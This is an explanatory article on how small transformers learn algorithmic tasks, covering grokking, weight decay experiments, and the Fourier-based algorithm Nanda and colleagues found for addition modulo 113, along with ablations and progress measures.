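# Small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks: sorting, grokking and phase transitions

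## Small transformers, algorithmic tasks and how they are taken apart

A transformer is the kind of neural network that underlies today's large language models. Like any neural network, it is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through repeated small corrections, so nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover that procedure. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this to a programmer trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

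Nobody can yet do this in full for a large model, so one branch of the field works with toy transformers. These are networks of one or two layers, trained from scratch on a single narrow task so that researchers can study them completely. The task is usually algorithmic, meaning that an exact rule determines the right answer, as in sorting a list or addition on a clock face.

### Clock arithmetic

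Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the clock starts again after 12, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Modulo 113, the clock's hours run from 0 to 112, so 3 + 5 is 8, but 60 + 70 is 17.

Each input number is a token, an item in a fixed list of symbols, and enters the network as a row of zeros with a single 1 in that token's slot. Nothing in this code marks the tokens as numbers, so 3 is no closer to 4 than it is to 90. Any orderly arrangement of the numbers inside a trained network therefore came from training.

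### One input, step by step

The main network of Nanda and colleagues has one layer and about 227,000 weights, by a count of its matrices. Given the input "3 5 =", it should produce 8.

The embedding matrix $W_E$ holds a list of 128 numbers for every token, and the network first looks up the lists for "3", "5" and "=". It then adds a second learned list to each, the positional embedding, which marks the first, second or third place. The three resulting vectors are the starting state of what Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream, a running total for each position. Every later component takes the stream as input and adds its output to it.

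So far the vector at "=" is the same for every sum, because neither the token nor its position ever changes. Information about the 3 and the 5 can reach "=" only through attention heads, the only parts of the network that move information between positions. This network has four. For "=", each head gives every position a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose one head puts 0.7 on the 3 and 0.3 on the 5. It compresses the vector at each position to 32 numbers with a matrix $W_V$, mixes them in that proportion, expands the mixture to 128 numbers with a matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at "=". In the trained network, the weight on "=" itself averaged only 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, so each head in effect divides its attention between the two numbers.

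Next comes the MLP, a layer of 512 neurons that processes each position separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers in the stream, adds a constant, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative (the rule known as ReLU). A further matrix turns the 512 outputs back into 128 numbers and adds them to the stream. Last, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the stream at "=" into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer. With $x$ for the stream at "=" after attention, and the constants left out,

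$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\big(x + W_{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}\,x)\big).$$

Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In a network that has learned the task, the logit for 8 is the largest by a wide margin.

### The QK and OV circuits

An attention head determines where it moves information from separately from what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues built their framework on this separation. Each part depends on its own product of weight matrices, and multiplying those matrices together gives a readable table with tokens along both sides.

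The QK ("query-key") circuit is the product $W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. Each entry is the attention score, before softmax, that the row's token gives to the column's token. Scores can only be compared within a row, because softmax normalizes each attending token's scores separately.

The OV ("output-value") circuit is the matrix $W_U W_O W_V W_E$. Each column corresponds to an attended token and each row to a possible answer. An entry is the amount the head adds to that answer's logit when it gives that token all of its attention. With less attention, the contribution shrinks proportionally.

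*Explaining the Transformer Circuits Framework by Example*, a tutorial on the forum LessWrong, shows both tables for a network with one head and no MLP, trained to output the largest number in a short list of integers from 0 to 63. Larger numbers receive higher scores in the QK table, so the head attends to the largest one. The high entries in the OV table lie along the diagonal, so each number raises its own logit most and the head copies the number it attends to. The QK table showed no pattern until the tutorial's author added the positional embeddings, which the plain product leaves out.

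Reading weights this way can also explain mistakes. A single head cannot treat three tokens as a unit, because the attending token and the answer are in different tables. Elhage and colleagues point out that if a head in a language model makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, a kind of error they found often.

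In the addition network, the MLP sits between the heads and the logits. ReLU is not a matrix multiplication, so the OV circuit splits into two tables: $W_{in} W_O W_V W_E$, from tokens to neurons, and $W_U W_{out}$, from neurons to logits. The QK circuit stays intact and becomes simpler, because the attending token is always "=", which leaves a single row with one score for each number. How a head divides its attention in "3 5 =" then depends only on the difference between the scores of 3 and 5.

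### Training

A training run starts from random weights. A number called the seed sets these weights and any other random choices, so reusing the seed reproduces the run, and changing it gives a different network for the same task.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues used 30 per cent of them as the training set and kept the rest as a test set, to check whether the network could answer sums it hadn't been trained on. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over the examples. A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 113 answers has a loss of about 4.7, and one that gives the right answer a probability close to 1 has a loss close to 0. Their main network finished with a test loss of 0.00000024.

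Each training step computes the loss on the whole training set and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Weight decay also shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step. In this experiment the proportion was one thousandth, so a weight that had no effect on the loss would halve in about 700 of the run's 40,000 steps. Among solutions that fit the training set equally well, weight decay favours those with small weights. It plays a large part in explanations of grokking, the pattern in which a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on unseen data only much later.

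### Reading weights, checking formulas, removing parts

Raw weights are hard to interpret. As Elhage and colleagues observe, one could rotate the axes of the residual stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and leave the network's outputs unchanged. The seventeenth number in an embedding therefore has no meaning of its own, and the researcher has to find a basis, a choice of axes, that makes the structure visible. One choice is to express the weights as tables from token to token. For clock arithmetic, the useful choice is the Fourier basis, which rewrites a list of 113 values, one for each hour, as a mixture of waves that go round the clock once, twice, and so on up to 56 times. Nanda and colleagues found that the embedding matrix of their main network had appreciable size at only 6 of the 56 frequencies, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

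A pattern like this is good evidence that the weights have structure, and it suggests what the algorithm might be. It is weaker evidence of what the rest of the network uses. The later parts of the network made significant use of only five of the six frequencies, which could not have been learned from the embedding alone. Finding no pattern proves even less, since the basis may be wrong, as it was with the table without positions.

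A hypothesis about the algorithm allows a more demanding check. It gives a formula for the value some intermediate quantity should have on any input, and researchers can run the network and compare. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 100 per cent for a perfect match. Nanda and colleagues proposed that their network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. From this they derived a formula with only five adjustable coefficients, and it explained 95 per cent of the variance in about 1.4 million logits, 113 for each possible input. With so few coefficients, the match is very unlikely to be luck. The match was less complete further inside the network, where a formula built on a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance for only 433 of the 512 neurons.

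A close match between a formula and a network's activations shows only that a quantity is present, not that the network uses it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) raise the same doubt about probes, which are separate classifiers that researchers train to detect information in a network's activations. They ask the reader to imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of it.

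To find out what the output depends on, researchers intervene. An ablation removes part of the network, or replaces it with something else, and measures the damage. When Nanda and colleagues set the output of the attention heads to zero, the loss rose to 24.3, far worse than even guessing. Their explanation also picked out ten directions in the space of neuron activity as the ones that carry the answer. Without those ten the loss was 5.27, again worse than guessing. With nothing but those ten it fell by half, so whatever else the neurons were passing on had been slightly harmful. They also replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas. The loss went up by 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. I̶n̶

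 that last test the formula itself was at stake, and not merely the importance of a part, which makes it the most telling of these results.

Ablation can show that the output depends on a part, but not what the part computes. Millière and Buckner stress that networks often spread information over many neurons, so removing a few disturbs everything they interact with and makes the damage hard to interpret. Removing a part that the network uses can also appear harmless if another part does the same work. The result can also depend on the metric. Removing the route by which the residual stream bypasses the MLP leaves accuracy unchanged but nearly quadruples the loss, from 0.00000024 to 0.00000091. Nanda and colleagues set this route aside because both losses are tiny. That seems fair in an account of how the network gets its sums right, but less so in a claim to have explained everything it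 does.

### Why researchers choose such tasks

Researchers know the right answer to every modular addition problem, and they can use mathematics to work out which algorithms a model might have learned. They can also test all 12,769 sums rather than a sample, which is impossible for a language model because it has too many possible inputs to list.

The tables are also small, and one for 113 numbers fits on a screen. Elhage and colleagues studied language models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, for which a single OV table has about 2.5 billion entries. They felt they understood their one-layer models roughly as one understands a large database, with no algorithmic mystery left but far too much content for anyone to hold in mind.

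Small transformers take so little compute to train that a run can be repeated hundreds of times with different seeds, model sizes or amounts of weight decay. Repetition helps to separate the effects of the task from the accidents of a single run. Nanda and colleagues did this on a small scale, training their main set-up with four more seeds.

The drawback is that these small transformers differ from the models people use. Nanda and colleagues left out layer normalisation, a rescaling step common in transformers, and acknowledge that a single circuit solves their task while larger models rely on many. Millière and Buckner add that toy models may differ from large language models in training objective and data as well as in size.

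The usual reason for expecting the results to carry over is the universality hypothesis, which holds that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Zoom In* as a deliberately speculative claim. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) states the hypothesis as different models learning similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks, and its experiments on small networks gave mixed support.

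## The first reports of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave the name "grokking" to the late jump from memorising to generalising. The verb "grok" comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land* and means to understand something completely.

### Filling in a table

The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, worked with tables of binary operations, which are rules that take two symbols and return a third. The table for addition modulo 97 has 97 rows and 97 columns, and the cell in row $x$ and column $y$ contains $x + y$ modulo 97. They trained a network on a random selection of cells and tested it on the rest, a task they compare to solving a Sudoku puzzle. Most of their dozen or so operations were arithmetic modulo 97. The others used the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where doing one reordering after another is equivalent to a third.

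As in the clock-arithmetic network, each number or reordering was represented by an arbitrary token. All the experiments used a transformer with two layers, four attention heads and about 400,000 weights, not counting the embeddings.

Their best-known run was on division modulo 97, where $x/y$ is the number that gives $x$ when multiplied by $y$. (One divided by two is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 1 modulo 97.) The network trained on half of the table and got nearly all of that half right in under 1,000 steps. It improved very little on the hidden half until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of it right. The researchers had turned off weight decay for this run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin, so the thousandfold gap is an extreme case.

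### Why the result was a surprise

The usual practice would have been to stop this run long before it succeeded. The loss on the hidden cells rose between about step 100 and about step 100,000, and a rising loss on unseen data is usually a sign of overfitting. The model also already got almost every training answer right, so there was no obvious reason to keep training.

The network also had enough capacity to memorise its training data. In a separate test, Power and colleagues replaced the answers to as many as 3,000 training equations with random wrong ones. The networks still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set, errors included, and up to 1,000 errors did little harm to generalisation. Since the networks could memorise thousands of arbitrary answers, they could have memorised the correct ones too, without ever generalising.

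Researchers already knew of double descent, in which the loss on unseen data falls, rises and falls again, typically as networks get larger. Power and colleagues thought grokking might be a different phenomenon. In their experiments, the second fall in loss sometimes came tens of thousands of passes through the training data after the training loss had become very small, and accuracy on unseen data never got worse in between.

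### When the delay is long and when it disappears

The delay grew sharply as the share of the table used for training shrank. When the task was to combine two reorderings and training used between 25 and 30 per cent of the table, each percentage point less data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent, which compounds to a five- to eightfold increase over the five points. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall slightly as the data shrank, so nearly all of the extra time came after the model had fit the training set.

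With much more data, accuracy on the training and hidden cells rose more or less together. With too little, the network never generalised within the training steps allowed. Grokking was typical only between these extremes, close to the smallest training set from which the network could generalise.

On the same task, with training limited to 100,000 steps, weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most of the other changes the researchers tried, such as adding noise or altering the learning rate (the size of each training step). Pulling the weights back towards their starting values also helped, though less than pulling them towards zero. Some networks generalised without weight decay if they were trained on a large enough share of the table.

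The amount of data needed also depended on the operation. Symmetric operations, such as $x + y$, tended to need less than similar ones in which the order counts, such as $x - y$. Power and colleagues suggest that a transformer can learn a symmetric rule by ignoring positions. Subtraction and division needed about the same amount of data because they are nearly the same task. Every non-zero number modulo 97 is a power of one fixed number, and dividing powers means subtracting their exponents, so division of non-zero numbers modulo 97 is subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. The renaming makes no difference to a network that receives only arbitrary tokens.

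Networks also learned a rule that divides when $y$ is odd and subtracts when it is even. But on $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, they memorised the training cells and did not generalise, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

### Patterns in the output weights

To see what the successful networks had learned, Power and colleagues plotted the rows of the output layer, one for each possible answer, using t-SNE. This method represents long lists of numbers as points in two dimensions and is designed to keep similar lists close together. In a network trained on modular addition, lines joining each number to the one eight higher formed a ring. In a network trained on reorderings, the points formed clusters that matched cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller closed family of reorderings divides the full set of 120.

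These patterns appeared in only some networks, and were clearer with weight decay. Nobody knew how the networks calculated their answers until Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a network trained on addition.

### How much weight decay

Several studies from 2026 repeated these experiments and varied the settings more systematically, but they do not all measure the same thing. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, measure the delay as the number of steps between 99 per cent accuracy on the training set and 99 per cent on the test set. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, counts any run that reaches 70 per cent accuracy on unseen sums, and so measures how often networks generalise, with or without a long delay. In the paper's example runs, accuracy on the training set was only briefly ahead.

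The studies broadly agree that with too little weight decay the network memorises without generalising in the time allowed, and with too much it learns nothing useful. Verma (2026) used 210 runs to locate the lower boundary at about 0.016 in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*. As weight decay increased from 0.1 to 2, the time to generalise fell from 1,090 passes through the training data to 83.

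| Study | Network and task | Too little | Most or all runs generalise | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manir and Rupa | One-layer transformer, addition modulo 97, 20% of table | 0.01 | 0.1 to 5 | Not reached |
| Manir and Rupa | Four MLP layers without attention, same task | 0.00001 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Verma | Four-layer transformer, addition modulo 97, 50% of table | Below about 0.016 | 0.1 to 2 | 10 |
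| Ootani | Two-layer transformer, addition modulo 10, 80% of table | 0 to 0.01 (20–27% of runs) | 0.1 (90% of runs) | 1 |

The numbers are not directly comparable between rows. The transformers were trained with AdamW, a training rule that multiplies the weight decay setting by the learning rate, so a setting of 1 with a learning rate of 0.001 shrinks the weights by one thousandth per step. Manir and Rupa trained the networks without attention with a different rule, which they say is why much smaller values worked for those networks.

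The lower boundary also depends on how long the researchers trained their models. In the one-layer transformers of *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), the delay was almost exactly inversely proportional to weight decay. In Xu's *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), a three-layer transformer with weak weight decay and a low learning rate generalised after about 570,000 steps, compared with about 3,000 in the main set-up. That run would have counted as a failure in Manir and Rupa's sweep, which stopped at 400,000 steps.

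Verma continued training 20 set-ups that had generalised. Over 20,000 passes through the data, four of them lost this ability. In one long run, test accuracy fell to 46 per cent.

### Depth, architecture and chance

The evidence on depth is weaker. Manir and Rupa trained networks made only of MLP layers on a fifth of the addition table, with five seeds each. Four of the five two-layer networks generalised, after delays of 20,000 to 210,000 steps. None of the four-layer networks generalised, but three of the eight-layer ones did. They conclude that greater depth requires stabilising features such as connections that skip layers. But their eight-layer networks were also twice as wide and used layer normalisation, so the comparison does not isolate depth.

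Manir and Rupa's later runs cast doubt on their four-layer result, because all five four-layer networks generalised with twice the width, three times the learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay. They explain the original failures in two incompatible ways, first saying that the networks were trapped in a memorised solution and then that weight decay had prevented them from memorising at all. The second explanation is more plausible, because they list no step at which these networks fitted the training set.

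The same change of settings reversed the ranking of activation functions, the rules that turn a neuron's weighted sum into its output. With the original settings, ReLU succeeded with two seeds out of five, and GELU, a smoother alternative, with none. With the new settings, both succeeded every time, and GELU's mean delay was about a quarter of ReLU's (45,600 steps against 196,800).

Attention is not essential to grokking. Verma found a similar dependence on weight decay in a network of MLP layers and in two kinds of recurrent network, which process a sequence one item at a time, although the boundary moved. Manir and Rupa compared a one-layer transformer with a four-layer MLP network and measured mean delays of 50,800 and 45,600 steps. With the best weight decay for each, the mean delays were 50,800 and 26,800 steps. They regard this second comparison as definitive, which is too confident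 given that the transformer's delays had a standard deviation of 38,745 steps over five seeds, and three earlier seeds at the same setting had averaged only 24,000.

Ootani's results show how little a single run can establish. Ootani took a network with 11,856 weights, already trained on a small amount of web text, and trained it further on addition modulo 10 with 300 seeds. Running the same calculation on four processor threads instead of one changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and hence the rounding, yet it reversed the outcome for 49 of the 300 seeds. The total number of successes rose only from 74 to 81.

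Small differences in design can also change the delay. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, 2026) added layer normalisation at various points in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition modulo 113. Normalising the input to the MLP made the network generalise soonest. Normalising only the inputs that determine where the heads attend kept it from generalising within 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues had left out layer normalisation, which simplified their analysis but also lengthened the delay compared with normalising the MLP input.

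### Size of the network and of the table

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the table for modular division, with ten seeds each. The smallest models learned neither the training half nor the held-out half. Somewhat larger models generalised with no delay, even when separate tests with random answers suggested that they could memorise the training set. Every seed showed a delay only above a certain size. For moduli 197 and 199, where half of the table contains many more examples, no size they tried produced a delay in all ten seeds.

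Other experiments also found shorter delays for larger tables. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), the mean delay fell from 2,086 steps modulo 53 to 585 modulo 127. The larger number of examples may not be the reason. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* also describes runs with larger training sets and the modulus fixed at 31. The delays stayed within about a third of the value predicted from the modulus, while a prediction from the number of examples was wrong by a factor of two to four.

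The share of possible inputs used for training still determines whether a network generalises at all. In Ootani's experiments on $ab + cd$ modulo 10, none of the ten networks trained on about 8 per cent of the inputs generalised, while all five trained on 40 per cent did.

### Operations that did not grok

Verma did 280 runs on four operations, at various levels of weight decay. About 70 per cent of the runs on addition, multiplication and division succeeded, but only 49 per cent of those on subtraction did. The gap is puzzling because division modulo 97 is essentially subtraction modulo 96 with the numbers relabelled.

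Xu's failures were clearer. Two-layer transformers trained on half of the table learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and $a^2 + b^2$ modulo 97, reaching 90 per cent test accuracy after about 1,900 to 3,400 steps. They never exceeded 78 per cent on $a^2 + ab + b^2$ or $a^3 + ab$. Half of the table may have been too little for $a^2 + ab + b^2$, although Power and colleagues list it among the operations that needed less data than closely related ones.

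*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) offers a partial explanation. Transformers easily learned expressions with $a + b$ or $a - b$ as a factor, but their embeddings for $a^2 + ab + b^2$ lacked the sparse wave pattern found in networks that had grokked. Having factors is not sufficient, because this expression also factors modulo 97, as $(a - 35b)(a - 61b)$.

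*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) divides modular functions into those that networks learn easily, those that take a lot of data and time, and those that the networks tested so far cannot learn. The failures in the last group may be due more to the limits of training than to those of networks in general. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), networks built from known solutions for addition and multiplication generalise on arbitrary modular polynomials, including some previously considered unlearnable.

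## Addition modulo 113: the algorithm found inside a transformer

Power and colleagues saw a ring in the output weights of a network that had grokked modular addition, but they could not say how the network used it. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a similar network does the addition. It turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and gives the highest score to the number whose angle matches the total. They named this the Fourier multiplication algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that later work calls it the Clock, in contrast to Pizza, an algorithm that some networks learn instead.

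The main network is the one-layer transformer described earlier, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It was trained on 30 per cent of all pairs for 40,000 epochs with a weight decay of 1. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which here equals one training step because every step used the whole set. Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent, while test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100 per cent. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), an earlier account of the same project, stresses that nobody had predicted this algorithm or done anything to encourage it.

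### Adding angles

If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, each number $a$ has the angle $2\pi a/113$, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. Reduction modulo 113 needs no extra step, because a full turn leads back to the start. Counting from 0 to 113 can also take more than one turn. At frequency $k$, it takes $k$ full turns, and the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$.

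The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine. For a single number $a$, it can look these up in the embedding matrix, which has separate entries for every number and so can hold the values of any function of one number, including $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$.

Combining the two numbers is harder. With $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ for their angles, it relies on the school identities for the sum of two angles:

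$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

The right-hand sides contain products of a function of $a$ and a function of $b$. A weight matrix can only multiply its inputs by fixed numbers and add the results, so these products have to come from the attention heads and the MLP.

To score a possible answer $c$, the network uses a third identity:

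$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

For each possible answer $c$, $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants, so the output matrices can store them as weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, which means $c$ is the right answer. The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum of these scores over a few frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies.

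### An example modulo 7

Take 3 + 5 on a clock with seven hours, where the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, each hour is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 has an angle of 154.3 degrees, with cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434. The number 5 has an angle of 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The first identity gives

$$(-0.901)(-0.223) - (0.434)(-0.975) \approx 0.623,$$

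and the second gives 0.782. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the angle of the number 1.

The table shows the score of each possible answer at frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the only distinct ones modulo 7.

| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
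| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers, 0 and 2, score 0.62. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. This is because each wrong answer scores high at one frequency and low at the others, while the right answer scores the maximum of 1 at all three.

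### Why several frequencies

Modulo 113, the positions on the circle are much closer together. At a single frequency, the closest wrong answers score about 0.9985, only about 0.0015 below the right one. Changing the frequency does not widen this margin because 113 is prime, so every frequency spreads the numbers over the same 113 positions and only changes which wrong answers come closest. At frequency 14, the closest are 8 above and 8 below the right answer.

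But at frequency 35 those two answers score −0.99, so adding the scores from the two frequencies eliminates them. The answers 16 away from the right one still score highly at both frequencies, but adding frequency 52 lowers their totals. When the main network's five key frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best of the 112 wrong answers scores about 2.6.

A network could use only one frequency if it scaled up its logits, since softmax depends on the differences between them. To match the main network's test loss, it would have to multiply the logits by about 10,000, compared with about 7 for five equally weighted frequencies. That would require larger weights, which weight decay discourages.

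This explains why one frequency is a poor choice, but not why the network used five. Nanda and Lieberum found that how many frequencies a network used, and which ones, varied between seeds, apparently arbitrarily.

### Evidence from the weights

Six frequencies stand out in the embedding matrix, and five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) are the key frequencies. Each head's attention and the activity of most neurons also rise and fall in regular waves as the input numbers change. The logits could contain 12,769 combinations of waves, one for each pair of inputs, but only 20 are of significant size, and all 20 are products of waves at the key frequencies.

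The matrix $W_U W_{out}$, which turns neuron activity into logits, provides stronger evidence that the network adds angles than regular waves, which do not show this on their own. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the matrix almost entirely from ten waves in $c$, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, with a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size.

Each of these ten waves multiplies one weighted sum of the neurons. If the account is right, the sum that multiplies $\cos(w_{14}c)$ should be proportional to $\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$, so the two products in the identity should have equal and opposite coefficients. The measured coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6. Across all ten sums, a single wave in $a+b$ explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance. The fitting procedure did not force the coefficients to match, so this is good evidence that the network uses the identities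 and not just waves.

The five-coefficient fit that explained 95 per cent of the logits' variance is a weighted sum of cosines, one for each key frequency, so it supports the whole formula.

### Where the multiplication happens

Two of the attention heads multiply waves directly. A head's output is a mixture of what it extracts from each number, $v(a)$ and $v(b)$. If it puts a share $A$ of its attention on the first number, the output is

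$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(v(a)+v(b)\big) + \big(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\big(v(a)-v(b)\big).$$

In every head, $A - \tfrac{1}{2}$ is close to a wave in $a$ minus the same wave in $b$. This form explains about 98 to 99 per cent of the variance in attention. In heads 0 and 2, $v$ consists mostly of waves at the same frequency as the attention (35 in one head, 52 in the other). Multiplying out the second term therefore gives products such as $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$, which the identities require.

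Heads 1 and 3 instead strengthen the waves in the embedding. Their attention follows the same wave with opposite signs, so when one puts 60 per cent on the first number, the other puts about 40 per cent on it. They extract almost the same information, which contains all five key frequencies, so adding their outputs cancels the products and leaves a stronger copy of the embedding's waves. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these heads make up for it.

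The MLP does the remaining multiplication. The 433 neurons that fit a single-frequency formula compute waves and products of waves. They form five groups, one for each key frequency, so the network runs the same calculation five times, largely in parallel. For example, the 44 neurons in the group for frequency 14 influence the logits only through $\cos(w_{14}c)$ and $\sin(w_{14}c)$.

Nanda and Lieberum describe the details of the multiplication as highly convoluted. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give a clearer account for a simpler network without attention, which they trained on the full addition table modulo 23. Each neuron's input weights follow a wave with some shift $\phi$, and its output weights follow a wave of the same frequency with shift $2\phi$. Their theory mostly replaces ReLU with squaring, so that a neuron computes

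$$\big(\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi)\big)^2.$$

Multiplying this out gives an expression that contains the term $\cos(w(a+b)+2\phi)$. Multiplying that term by the output weight $\cos(wc+2\phi)$ gives half of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, the score the algorithm needs, plus a term that depends on $\phi$. The shifts in each frequency group are spread almost evenly around the circle, so these extra terms cancel across neurons. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among noisy voters. The cancellation is incomplete, because the same algebra leaves false peaks at $c = 2a$ and $c = 2b$, each half as high as the peak at the right answer.

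### Replacing and removing parts

Nanda and colleagues then replaced parts of the main network with the corresponding pieces of the algorithm, or removed whatever the algorithm does not use.

| Change to the network | Loss, in units of 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 |
| 433 neurons replaced by their fitted formulas | 2.5 |
| Straight line in place of softmax in the attention heads | 2.1 |
| Neuron activity limited to the ten directions that carry the answer | 1.2 |
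| Only key frequencies kept in the logits | 0.72 |
| Neurons limited to waves in $a+b$ at key frequencies | 0.55 |
| Logits replaced by the sum of five cosines | 0.47 |

Most of the changes lowered the loss, in one case by 80 per cent, which suggests that the parts outside the algorithm add a little noise. As another sign of this, Nanda and Lieberum found that the finished network still had a slightly lower loss on training sums than on unseen ones, so some memorisation must have survived.

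The percentages overstate the importance of the improvements, because all of these losses are tiny. The researchers themselves dismissed a nearly fourfold increase in loss, from removing the path around the MLP, as too small to matter. By that standard, the table shows only that the simplified networks work about as well as the original. The evidence that the network needs the five key frequencies is that removing any one of them from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

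### Other seeds and set-ups

The networks trained from the four other seeds showed the same pattern, each with three or four key frequencies, though the set was different every time. Removing the key frequencies raised each network's loss to between 6.5 and 11, worse than the 4.7 that results from giving every answer equal probability. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss to about a quarter of its original value.

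Nanda and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, the modulus and the number of layers. They conclude that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the algorithm. In some of these networks, the algorithm is clearly present but describes the network less completely than it does the main one. In one trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, the formula explained only 64 per cent of the variance in the logits, although the network got almost every sum right. In five two-layer transformers, it explained between 84 and 92 per cent.

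Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, departed further from the pattern. Their embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies, and those with the least dropout used eight or nine key frequencies. The researchers suggest that these networks needed more training and that dropout forces a network to build in redundancy.

### Restricted and excluded loss

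Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could search saved copies of the network from earlier in training for early signs of the algorithm. They used progress measures, quantities that change gradually before performance jumps and that track what causes the jump. Boaz Barak and colleagues had introduced the idea while studying sparse parity, a different learning task.

*Restricted loss* is the loss from the algorithm's contribution to the logits alone. To compute it, the researchers keep only the constant part and the waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies. A low value means that the algorithm can already solve the task by itself.

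To measure *excluded loss*, the researchers do the opposite, deleting only the key-frequency waves and computing the loss on the training set. Memorised answers should be spread thinly over all frequencies, so deleting a few should hardly affect them. If the loss rises, the network has come to depend on the algorithm even for sums it could have answered from memory.

Both measures depend on hindsight because they use key frequencies taken from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes this as the usual procedure and considers grokking the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. A variant removes some of the hindsight by computing excluded loss for all 56 frequencies and taking the highest value. It produced curves that looked broadly similar, but it still requires knowing that the network works with waves.

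### Three phases of training

The two measures, together with the size of the weights, divide the main run into three phases before it settles down.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls | Rises |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises | Falls |
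| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | Falls sharply |

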